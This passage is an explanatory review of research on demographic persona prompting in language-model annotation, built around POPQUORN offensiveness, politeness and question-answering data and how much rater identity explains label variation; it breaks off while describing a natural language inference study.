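# How the labelling task changes the effect of stated rater demographics on language model annotations

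## What does it mean to ask a model to label text as a particular person?

Annotation means labelling pieces of text, for example marking a comment as offensive, an email as polite or a word as a verb. Developers of language technology use these labels to train and test their systems, and for decades they got them by asking people. Large language models now do part of that work. A prompt can also tell the model to imitate a particular person, such as a retired woman of 72, in the hope that its labels will be closer to hers. Researchers call this demographic prompting (also sociodemographic or persona prompting). How much it changes the labels, and whether it improves them, depends a good deal on what the model has to rate.

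*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) points out that an elderly woman might take offence at a message to a "bro" that a teenage boy would find fine. Neither would have misread it. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the invented message "relax bro, nobody asked you" on a five-point scale from "not offensive" to "extremely offensive", and the model answers "not offensive". The researcher then sends the same request with a sentence in front stating that the model is a White woman of 72, retired, with a college degree, and the model answers "moderately offensive", two steps higher. The two outputs alone don't show whether retired women of 72 would actually choose that label.

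### One right answer or several

Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, describes how labelled datasets are usually made. Researchers collect the texts, write guidelines for what to mark, choose the possible labels and recruit several raters to label each text. They then merge the raters' answers, most simply by majority vote, into a single "gold standard" label that is treated as the truth. If five raters see the "bro" message and three find it harmless, the dataset records it as harmless and doesn't show that two raters disagreed.

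For some questions, it is sensible to assume a single right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the examples of whether a picture contains a bird and whether "learn" is a verb. For questions such as whether a comment is toxic, she prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. She keeps the word "error" for things like slips of attention, and admits that error and variation are hard to tell apart in real data.

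Researchers questioned the assumption of a single correct label before the current interest in offensive language. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked raters which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms, a task where one might expect a right answer. The raters all agreed that a sentence about antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence about the Second World War, when antibiotics ran short and people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The disagreement was informative because it identified the vaguer sentence.

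Basile extended the argument to tasks where the raters themselves differ. He defines a task as objective if a judgment depends only on the thing judged, and as subjective if it also depends on the judge. When people's opinions on a subjective task diverge, he argues, all of them are correct, so dataset makers should give them equal weight and publish every individual label. A year later, he and three co-authors named this position "data perspectivism" in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), distinguishes weak perspectivism, which only collects and keeps the individual labels, from strong perspectivism, which also uses them to train and test models.

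A company that moderates posts under a written policy needs a dataset in which raters apply that policy, whatever they think of it, rather than one that keeps every opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation, and call the surveying of personal views descriptive annotation. They compared the two by having 60 raters, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 74% of the time on average, while raters with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. The third group got the same question as the guideline group but only a short definition of hate speech. Its raters agreed 73% of the time, so the definition alone made almost no difference to agreement.

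Aroyo and Welty would not take the 94% as a sign of quality, because they argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, by pushing raters into choices they may not believe in. Both positions are defensible, depending on what the labels are for. If detailed guidelines can take most of the personal judgment out of a rating task, as the experiment suggests, then an age or race stated in a prompt should be able to affect a model's labels mainly where the guidelines are thin or missing.

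Researchers still dispute whether each text has a single correct label. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, say the practice of assuming one rests on a "positivistic fallacy". Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn that some assumptions about why raters disagree still need attention even after the perspectivist critique. A recent survey, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator. A demographic profile changes only the annotator, so it can't make the typhus sentence any less vague.

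### From profile to label

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique as adding sociodemographic information to a prompt so that the output matches how the people described would answer. A researcher using it makes four choices, each of which can affect the result.

Schäfer and colleagues based their profiles on real people. For every text, they picked three people who had rated it and wrote each one's gender, race, age, occupation and education into a fixed sentence beginning "You are a person of gender". A second version put "Imagine" in front. Beck and colleagues instead asked the model how a person with the stated attributes would rate the text, and their profiles replaced occupation with political affiliation. Both designs state all five attributes together, so no single request isolates the effect of one attribute, such as age.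 The researchers have to estimate it by averaging or regression over many requests.

The task question comes next, followed by the answer options. Schäfer and colleagues asked the model how it rated the offensiveness or politeness of the text, gave it five phrases to choose from for each task (from "not polite" to "extremely polite" for politeness), and told it to return only the label.

Researchers can obtain a label from a model in two ways. With open models, whose internal probabilities can be inspected, Beck and colleagues added each possible label to the end of the prompt in turn, computed its probability, and took the most likely one. With closed models, they matched the model's output to the list of labels. The first method always yields a label, even where the model would have generated something else. Matching text reveals these cases. Schäfer and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and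 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 25 of them among many thousands of requests. Fourteen were Polish texts for which GPT-4o gave its label in Polish, and eight more were GPT-4o responses requesting further input. Schäfer and colleagues filled these gaps with the lowest label, "not offensive" or "not polite", which is harmless at that rate but would not be at a higher one.

Measuring a profile's effect requires a comparison with an unconditioned prompt, which contains the same request but no particular profile. Schäfer and colleagues wrote one that left the person out and one that described a person of "any gender, any race, any age", found that the two produced similar results, and averaged them. Because any added sentence might change a label, they also ran placebo prompts with irrelevant facts such as a house number.

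### Human differences, sensitivity and group alignment

Three questions tend to run together in discussions of this technique:

- Do people in different groups rate the text differently?
- Does the model's label move when the prompt names a group? This is sensitivity.
- Does the label move toward the ones that real members of the group give? This is a gain in group alignment.

Each question needs different evidence. The question about people needs only human ratings, and the question about sensitivity needs only model outputs. Measuring group alignment requires both for the same texts, along with the raters' demographics. Beck and colleagues used seven datasets, but only two described their raters, so for the other five they borrowed profiles from the raters of one of those two. With borrowed profiles, researchers can test whether the labels change, but not whether they move toward the labels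 of people who fit the profile, because nobody knows which of the original raters fit which description.

A model can be sensitive and still get worse. Here are invented average ratings for a batch of "bro" messages, on a scale from 1 (not offensive) to 5:

| Who is rating | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real women over 60 | 3.0 |
| Model, unconditioned prompt | 2.5 |
| Model, profile of a woman over 60 | 1.8 |

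The profile moved the model's average by 0.7 points, a large shift on a five-point scale, but it moved it further from the real women's average, from 0.5 points away to 1.2. Anyone who looked only at the two model rows would miss this and conclude that the profile works. A shift in the right direction can also go too far. If the profile had raised the model's average to 4.2, the model would have overshot and again finished 1.2 points away.

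Conversely, a model's labels can be close to a group's ratings before the prompt names the group, and hardly change when it does. Schäfer and colleagues looked for the models' "default" rater by checking whose ratings the labels produced without a profile resembled, and which profiles changed the labels least. They got different answers from the two methods and rightly did not treat that as a contradiction.

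Studies measure sensitivity to a profile in different ways. Beck and colleagues gave each text five profiles, took the majority label across them, and counted how often it differed from the label without a profile. That count treats a change from "not toxic" to "slightly toxic" the same as a change to "extremely toxic", and if two profiles change the label in opposite directions, the majority may hide both changes. Schäfer and colleagues averaged the size of the change in scale points and ignored its direction, so random variation raises the average. The two figures are not interchangeable, so comparisons between tasks are safest within one study.

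### The POPQUORN data

Much of the evidence on offensiveness and politeness comes from one dataset, POPQUORN, which includes demographic information about its raters. Pei and Jurgens (2023) built it for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* to study how raters' backgrounds affect different kinds of labelling, and chose four tasks that vary in how much they depend on the rater's judgement.

| Task | What each rater did | Texts | Raters | Annotations |
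|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness rating | Rated Reddit comments from 1 to 5 | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Question answering | Highlighted the answer to a question in a passage | 1,000 | 459 | 4,576 |
| Politeness rewriting | Rewrote work emails to sound more polite | 1,429 | 257 | 2,346 |
| Politeness rating | Rated work emails from 1 to 5 | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |

Question answering is the one task of the four that seems objective, though 305 of its 1,000 questions have no answer in the passage. The emails come from the Enron archive, and the politeness raters saw both the originals and the rewriting group's versions. Both rating tasks asked for a personal reaction. Raters imagined reading the comment on Reddit, or getting the email from a colleague, and said how offensive or polite they found it. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive annotation, and it gives a rater's identity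 about as much room to affect the labels as any labelling task could.

Pei and Jurgens recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, which can supply a sample that matches the US population in sex, age and race. Raters earned $12 an hour. After labelling, they were given a questionnaire about themselves, which they could decline to answer. On the offensiveness task, more than 95% filled it in.

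Each task's pool of raters is representative of the population in sex, age and race, but not necessarily in education or occupation, and the smaller set of people who rated any one text may not be representative at all. A Reddit comment got 8.7 ratings on average, so a group that makes up an eighth of the population contributes about one of them, and often none. Comparisons between groups therefore have to pool many texts. Pei and Jurgens also favoured borderline comments instead of sampling Reddit at random, because they guessed that a rater's background would matter most for those. If they were right, their data show a bigger effect of background than everyday comments would.

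A difference in scale labels also complicates comparisons between models and these raters. On the human scale, 5 meant "very offensive", but in Schäfer and colleagues' prompts "very offensive" was the fourth option and "extremely offensive" the fifth. A person and a model that both choose "very offensive" therefore differ by one point. This doesn't affect sensitivity, which compares the model with itself, but it makes claims about the absolute gap between model and human ratings less reliable.

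### Agreement, and where the variation comes from

Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement to expect if chance alone had dealt out the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items as 0 or 1. They match on six, which sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, and two marks drawn at random from that pool would differ about 44% of the time. Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 before rounding: barely better than chance. Something similar lies behind the hate speech experiment,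 where the raters with 74% agreement scored only 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, and those with guidelines scored 0.78.

For rating scales, alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. The version for evenly spaced scales squares the difference between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

POPQUORN's alphas are 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. Content analysts commonly discard data below 0.667, which would rule out both sets. A perspectivist would object that this rule assumes each item has a right answer. Alpha can't show which view is correct, because careless raters, vague texts and honest differences of opinion all lower it. Basile made the point with a simulation in which ten artificial annotators from two backgrounds labelled 1,000 items, and he varied the task's difficulty and subjectivity separately.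 The more subjective the task, the less the accuracy of a classifier trained on the majority labels reflected the task's difficulty. When he trained and scored a separate classifier for each annotator, accuracy reflected difficulty again.

To find out how much of the variation has to do with who is rating, researchers turn to a mixed-effects regression. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + effects of the rater's demographics + offset for the text + remainder

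The demographic effects are "fixed", meaning that the regression estimates one number for each category relative to a reference group, such as the average difference between raters over 65 and raters aged 18 to 25. The text offsets are "random", meaning that the regression allows some comments to be more offensive than others and estimates how much they vary. This lets it compare people who rated different comments without attributing differences between the comments to the raters.

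Pei and Jurgens used this set-up with gender, age, race and education as fixed effects. As they describe it, their regression has no offset for the individual rater. This is a weakness because each person supplied about 50 ratings, and someone who is harsh on everything will be harsh in all of them. Treating those ratings as independent understates the uncertainty about group differences. Schäfer and colleagues more cautiously gave both texts and raters their own offsets when they measured the distance between models and people.

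The regression also yields shares of variation. In ordinary regression that is the job of R², the proportion of variance explained, but with several layers of variation it is not obvious which layer should count as unexplained, as *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* notes. The usual way out is to report two figures, for which *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data* gives the formulas:

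marginal R² = V_fixed / (V_fixed + V_random + V_residual)

conditional R² = (V_fixed + V_random) / (V_fixed + V_random + V_residual)

Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 1.50, of which demographics account for 0.03, the texts for 0.60, and everything else for 0.87. Marginal R², the figure to use for the effect of identity, is then 0.02, meaning that the rater's demographics explain 2% of the variation. Conditional R² is 0.42, meaning that demographics and text together explain 42%. The other 58% comes from everything else, including temperament, mood and misclicks. If a regression also gives each rater an offset, conditional R² includes those personal differences too, so conditional figures from differently built regressions are hard to compare.

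Group membership can explain a tiny share of the variance in ratings even when groups plainly differ. If one rater in eight belongs to a group that rates everything 0.2 points higher, a large enough study will almost certainly detect the gap. But the gap adds only 0.2² × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.004, to the variance, which is 0.3% of the total in the example above.

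## How much does a rater's identity change ratings of offensiveness and politeness?

In the POPQUORN data, most gaps between demographic groups are under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens estimated them with the same regression for both rating tasks, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails.

Each figure below is the average difference in ratings, in scale points, between a group and its reference group when the text and the rater's other attributes stay the same. A positive figure means the group's ratings were higher than the reference group's, so "more offensive" in one column and "more polite" in the other. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

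| Group | Reference group | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.022 (n.s.) | −0.042 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 | −0.048 (n.s.) |
| Black | Asian | +0.184 | +0.192 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.405 | +0.057 (n.s.) |
| White | Asian | −0.104 | +0.060 |
| Aged 25–29 | 18–25 | −0.185 | +0.291 |
| Aged 30–34 | 18–25 | −0.165 | +0.078 |
| Aged 35–39 | 18–25 | −0.142 | +0.169 |
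| Aged 40–44 | 18–25 | −0.037 (n.s.) | +0.137 |
| Aged 45–49 | 18–25 | −0.087 | +0.296 |
| Aged 50–54 | 18–25 | −0.141 | +0.305 |
| Aged 54–59 | 18–25 | +0.001 (n.s.) | +0.198 |
| Aged 60–64 | 18–25 | +0.309 | +0.249 |
| Over 65 | 18–25 | +0.117 | +0.209 |
| College degree | High school | −0.015 (n.s.) | −0.145 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.052 (n.s.) | −0.135 |

Race and age are associated with offensiveness ratings in this regression, but education is not. Men's and women's ratings hardly differ, which surprised Pei and Jurgens because earlier work on toxic language had found a gender gap. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters did, the latter being the widest racial gap in the table. Raters aged 60 to 64 gave the highest scores of any age group, possibly because older people see less of the language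 that is normal on Reddit.

On politeness, people with a college degree rated the same email about 0.15 points lower than people with a high school degree did. Pei and Jurgens connect this with social standing, which tends to rise with education, but their regression doesn't include a measure of standing, so it can't test the idea. Every older age group rated the emails as more polite than 18-to-25-year-olds did. The difference between women and men is statistically significant for politeness, but it is only 0.04 points and is detectable mainly because there are 25,000 ratings.

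The college gap is less than a fifth of the difference between the original Enron emails, which averaged 2.8 for politeness, and the versions that other participants rewrote to sound more polite, which averaged 3.6. A model that imitated these groups accurately would shift its average rating by a few tenths of a point when the prompt named a different group, and rarely by a whole point.

Some of the gaps may arise because certain groups are more willing to use the top of a scale, whatever it measures. Black raters and raters aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings on both tasks, although a high rating means offensive on one and polite on the other. This can't explain all the gaps, since raters aged 25 to 29 scored below the youngest group on offensiveness and well above it on politeness. The regressions can't separate how people use a scale from how they feel about a text.

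### Fifty ratings from one person

Each person gave about 50 ratings, and the regression behind the table doesn't account for some raters being stricter than others, so it overstates how certain the group gaps are. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the offensiveness analysis with and without a separate baseline for each rater. The coefficients barely changed. For example, the gap between Black and Asian raters was 0.183 points without the baselines and 0.187 with them. But its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The other standard errors grew by about the same factor, and no demographic gap remained significant.

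This doesn't show that the groups agree, because there are too few raters to tell. With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with Black raters scoring comments anywhere from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher than Asian raters. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, count 65 non-white raters among the 262 on this task, and the regression divides most of them among three racial groups. The age differences came closest to remaining statistically significant. Raters between 25 and 39 scored comments 0.26 to 0.30 points below raters over 65, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08.

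Maurer and colleagues did not rerun the politeness regression, which had 506 raters. If its standard errors grew by the same factor, the gap between college and high school raters would stay significant, as would five of the nine age gaps, but the race and gender gaps would not. The true factor could be larger or smaller, depending on how much raters differ in how strictly they judge emails in general. Still, the current evidence for an identity effect is, if anything, slightly stronger for politeness than for offensiveness.

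The growth in the standard errors also gives a rough estimate of how much individual strictness matters. For an attribute that belongs to the rater, the relation is approximately

(growth in standard error)² = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation among ratings of the same text that comes from some people being stricter than others across the board. Here the growth is about 3.56, which squares to 12.7, and m is about 50. That puts ρ at 0.24. So nearly a quarter of the disagreement about a given comment comes from personal strictness that gender, age, race and education do not account for.

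### How much of the variation demographics explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in ratings rater attributes explain across ten datasets, including both POPQUORN rating tasks. For each dataset, they regressed the ratings on all the recorded rater attributes, with a separate offset for each text. For comparison, they added one survey question, the presidential vote in the 2012 American National Election Studies. The table gives marginal R² for attributes alone and conditional R² for attributes and text together.

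| Task and texts | Recorded about the raters | Attributes alone | Attributes and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, POPQUORN emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 45.4% |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| Toxicity, 299 texts, raters in 87 countries | Demographics | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Toxicity, 626 texts, US raters | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 61.1% |
| Toxicity, 106,035 texts, US raters | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 34.9% |
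| Social acceptability, 291 texts, raters in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 51.3% |
| Social acceptability, 9,740 texts, mostly US raters | Demographics | 9.7% | 43.2% |
| Irony, 2,994 texts, raters in five countries | Demographics | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Sentiment, 14,071 texts, US raters | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 32.9% |
| Social bias, 35,504 texts, US and Canadian raters | Demographics | 3.1% | 75.8% |
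| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – |

Both POPQUORN tasks rank near the bottom for the share of variation in ratings that demographics explain. Even after differences between texts are set aside, demographics explain only about 4% of the remaining variation for offensiveness and 2.5% for politeness. If someone already knew how people in general rate a text, learning one person's gender, age, race and education would reduce the typical error in predicting that person's rating by about 2% for the offensiveness of a comment and a little over 1% for the politeness of an email.

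Attributes can predict answers to the vote question very well, but that question isn't directly comparable to rating texts. The 71.9% reflects political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and every respondent answered the same question, so none of the total variation comes from differences between texts. Hu and Collier note that political polarisation has made American voters more predictable, and argue that judging whether a tweet is hateful leaves more room for personal interpretation.

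The table doesn't support ranking tasks by how much identity matters, because the figures vary widely within the same task. Demographics explain 0.5% of the variation in one social acceptability dataset and 9.7% in the other. For toxicity, the range is 1.7% to 10.6%, though the top figure includes raters' attitudes and behaviour. *Beyond Consensus* describes identity effects as weaker and less consistent for less socially charged tasks such as sentiment. Hu and Collier's figure is higher for sentiment than for offensiveness, but the sentiment figure also includes attitudes, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the survey's claim. Who the raters were, what the researchers asked them about themselves and which texts they saw all seem to matter about as much as the name of the task.

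Shares of variance can also differ where coefficients look similar. Black raters' scores are about 0.19 points higher than Asian raters' on both POPQUORN tasks, and the age coefficients look larger for politeness, yet demographics explain twice as large a share of the variation in offensiveness ratings as in politeness ratings. This can happen because a coefficient measures one group's distance from the reference group, while the share of variance depends on how far all the groups are from the overall average and how many people are in each.

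The reference group for age, raters aged 18 to 25, gave the lowest politeness ratings, and the other nine age groups lie fairly close together above them. For offensiveness, the other groups range from 0.185 below the youngest raters to 0.309 above them. If all ten age groups were the same size, age would add about 0.021 to the variance of the offensiveness ratings and only 0.009 to the variance of the politeness ratings. If the 60-to-64s had been the reference group, most of the politeness coefficients for age would have been much smaller, but the share of variance would have been the same.

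The share of variation attributed to demographics also depends on the choice of texts, because more varied texts increase the total variation. Of the 3,718 emails, 2,346 were rewrites meant to sound more polite, so the collection mixes blunt and courteous messages by design, and the texts account for 44% of the variation in ratings. The Reddit comments, which Pei and Jurgens picked with a preference for borderline cases, account for 29%. Including more obviously vile and obviously harmless comments would have raised the texts' share and lowered that of demographics, even if every rater had kept the same opinions.

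*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels for sexist tweets. Demographics and everything else accounted for the remaining 8%. Ethnicity had a significant effect on the labels, but gender and age did not. The analysis uses odds ratios instead of scale points, so the 92% is not directly comparable with Hu and Collier's percentages.

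### Differences that show up only on some texts

All these figures average over texts. If older people react more strongly than younger people to slurs but no differently to ordinary rudeness, a single coefficient for age will hide that difference. Hu and Collier call their own regression a weak baseline partly for this reason, since it includes no interactions between attributes.

Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets on harmful language. They described each text by features such as its number of hateful words or named people, and let these features interact with the raters' attributes. Some of the hundreds of possible effects would look large by chance, so they used a statistical method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, and kept only those that were clearly different from zero. For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, they kept seven effects. Five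 were features of the text and two were interactions between the text and the rater, while no demographic attribute had a clear effect on its own. Hateful words raised the ratings of older people more than those of younger people, and men and women responded differently to comments that mention people by name.

So identity may matter more for some comments than the overall gaps suggest, but any particular interaction may not be reliable. In one of the other datasets, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had rated the same texts under the same guidelines, but only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

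A different labelling task gave a similar result. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) collected 28,775 annotations from 543 people in the UK and the US. The raters read comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube and ticked which of ten social dimensions they saw in each, such as conflict, support, status or trust. The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on the labels, while the raters' gender, age and education had modest effects.

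Men ticked an average of 1.83 dimensions per comment and women 1.70, and they also favoured somewhat different dimensions. The difference in which dimensions they favoured is highly significant, but even a weak association can be significant with roughly 50,000 ticks, and this one is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also treats every tick as independent although each person labelled about 50 comments, the same problem that kept the offensiveness results from holding up.

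The figures reported by Cercas Curry and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that people in the same demographic group agree with one another more than raters do overall. If gender were a major source of disagreement, women would agree noticeably more with one another than raters in general do. Alpha for whether a YouTube comment expresses conflict is 0.36 among all raters, 0.36 among women and 0.34 among men. On Reddit, women agree with one another slightly less than the whole pool does.

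Hu and Collier had suggested that personality might account for some of the variation that demographics leave unexplained. The P1SCO raters took a ten-question personality test, and its correlations with their labelling were also small. Such a short test is crude, but the result suggests that a slightly richer rater profile may not explain the remaining variation.

### From groups to individuals

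The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that individuals behave as their group does on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that any particular white rater will.

One study tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity annotations by 5,002 people. The researchers started with a system in which a shared language model processes the comment and a small separate component for each rater predicts that person's label. They then added components shared by everyone in a group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups, which kept the system the same size but removed any real link to demographics.

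The group components did not help. For women, the score was 62.2 out of 100 without them, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 respectively. No difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

This is open to a good objection, which Orlikowski and colleagues partly raise themselves. Their system had already learned from other labels by the same people, roughly 17 each on average. Once a system has learned how someone labels, knowing their age adds little. But a researcher who gives a language model a demographic profile usually has no labels from the person described. The experiment also used one attribute at a time, so it could not detect patterns specific to a combination, such as older women with little schooling.

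Gordon and colleagues (2022) had found, on the same toxicity data, that group information improved predictions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gordon and colleagues compared their system with one that predicted a single merged label for everybody. Some of their improvement may have come from predicting each rater's label separately rather than from the group information.

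Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the test missing from the first experiment. The team included both creators of POPQUORN, whose offensiveness and politeness ratings were used for two of the five tasks. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text with an arbitrary number identifying the rater. For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

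The gain with familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of attributes nobody else shared. There was no consistent gain for common profiles. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can associate her personal habits with it without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

This is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment, but it doesn't rule out real group differences. The score counted exact matches with one of five labels (three in one task), and a shift of 0.2 points often won't change the most likely label. The model also had only 262 or 506 raters from whom to learn what members of any group have in common. And a gap that barely helps predict one person's rating can still matter for averages, because individual differences cancel out across many raters while the group difference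 remains. If the 0.29-point gap is real, a platform that set its moderation threshold by White raters' average would systematically leave up comments that Black raters on average find too offensive.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reached a compatible result without using demographics to make its predictions. Its model represented each rater with a set of numbers adjusted to fit that person's labelling, which raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 raters each. On sentiment ratings, people with similar labelling habits formed clusters, and the most typical demographics differed between clusters, so habits and demographics do overlap. But for raters who were not in the training data, the method did not improve accuracy, and on the sentiment data it lowered it.

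By contrast, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while numbers identifying each rater made the predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models may explain the conflicting results, but they do not resolve the question.

A rater's identity may also matter more when the text is about the rater's own group. Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that people tend to judge attacks on their own group as more toxic, for example when LGBTQ raters read homophobic comments. Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to be more useful on such data than on their own broad mix of toxic comments. POPQUORN is not well suited to checking this, because Pei and Jurgens selected comments by offensiveness and emails by politeness, regardless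 of whom they were about.

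## Do seemingly objective tasks escape the effect?

People rate offensiveness and politeness by their reaction to a text, so it is no surprise if ratings differ between groups. But results can also differ between groups on tasks that seem to leave no room for personal reactions. Schäfer and colleagues call tasks such as marking names in a text or judging whether one sentence follows from another "seemingly objective". POPQUORN's question answering task also fits this description, and its raters' results varied with their race, age and education.

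### Reading comprehension

Pei and Jurgens gave each rater on this task about ten questions from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading comprehension dataset. It supplies a reference answer wherever the passage contains one, which was the case for 695 of the 1,000 questions. Pei and Jurgens scored the words that each rater highlighted against the reference with F1, which combines two proportions:

precision = shared words / words highlighted

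recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and a rater highlights "Polish physicist Marie Curie". Half of the highlighted words are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. The rater included both reference words, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. F1 ranges from 0, when the answers have no words in common, to 1 for a perfect match.

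The next table gives the difference in F1 between each group and its reference group, estimated with the same kind of regression used for the two rating tasks.

| Group | Reference group | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.031 |
| Non-binary | Men | +0.008 (n.s.) |
| Black | Asian | −0.092 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.149 |
| White | Asian | −0.062 |
| Aged 25–29 | 18–25 | +0.012 (n.s.) |
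| Aged 30–34 | 18–25 | +0.040 (n.s.) |
| Aged 35–39 | 18–25 | −0.050 (n.s.) |
| Aged 40–44 | 18–25 | +0.072 |
| Aged 45–49 | 18–25 | +0.079 |
| Aged 50–54 | 18–25 | +0.116 |
| Aged 54–59 | 18–25 | +0.072 |
| Aged 60–64 | 18–25 | +0.002 (n.s.) |
| Over 65 | 18–25 | +0.008 (n.s.) |
| College degree | High school | +0.027 (n.s.) |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.060 |

These gaps mean something different from gaps in offensiveness ratings. If Black raters find a comment more offensive than White raters do, neither group has to be wrong. But if a passage gives a date and a rater highlights a different one, she has misread it or stopped paying attention, whatever her background. Pei and Jurgens describe differences on the more subjective tasks as valid views. For question answering, they point instead to unequal schooling and economic opportunity, which earlier research had linked to reading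 ability, and to practice, since people whose jobs involve reading tend to read better.

This explanation only partly fits the table, and their survey couldn't test it. The regression already controls for level of education, so unequal schooling could explain the gaps only if people with the same qualification had received schooling of different quality. Reading ability is supposed to rise moderately with age, yet raters over 60 scored no better than the youngest group. The gaps between minority and White raters, which the explanation is mainly about, are also smaller than they first appear in the table, at 0.030 for Black raters and 0.087 for Hispanic raters.

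The regression again has no separate baseline for each rater, but this matters less with ten answers per person than it did with fifty ratings. If individual skill explained about 0.24 of the variation here, as personal strictness did for offensiveness, the standard errors would grow by a factor of about 1.8. Only two gaps would then remain significant, the one between Hispanic and Asian raters and the one between raters aged 50 to 54 and the youngest raters.

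F1 is also an imperfect measure of comprehension. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases with scores below 1 and found that raters could mostly locate the right answer but often highlighted more than necessary. By their count, the SQuAD reference was correct in only 12 of the 50. In 8 cases the raters were right and the reference was wrong, and in 2 both were wrong. This leaves 28 cases unexplained. The counts total 50 if *only* the reference was right in the 12 cases and both answers were acceptable in the other 28. The reference would then be wrong in 10 cases, rather than the 38 implied by a literal reading.

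Raters lost points for correct answers. The two extra words in the Marie Curie example lowered the score by 0.33, about twice the widest gap between any two groups in the table. A group whose members tend to highlight whole phrases would score lower even if they understood the text just as well. Raters who gave a question the top difficulty score were more precise, so highlighting seems to vary with how people approach a question. The data show that answers varied with demographics, but they are weaker evidence that comprehension did.

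### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers have collected very large numbers of labels for some of these sentence pairs, but have usually analysed them without information about the raters.

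Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". They rescaled each rater's answers to the same average and spread, which removes most of the differences in overall strictness that mattered so much for offensiveness. Then they fitted two statistical models to the answers. The first was a single bell curve, the shape expected if everyone aimed at the same answer and missed by a random amount. The second allowed several bell curves.

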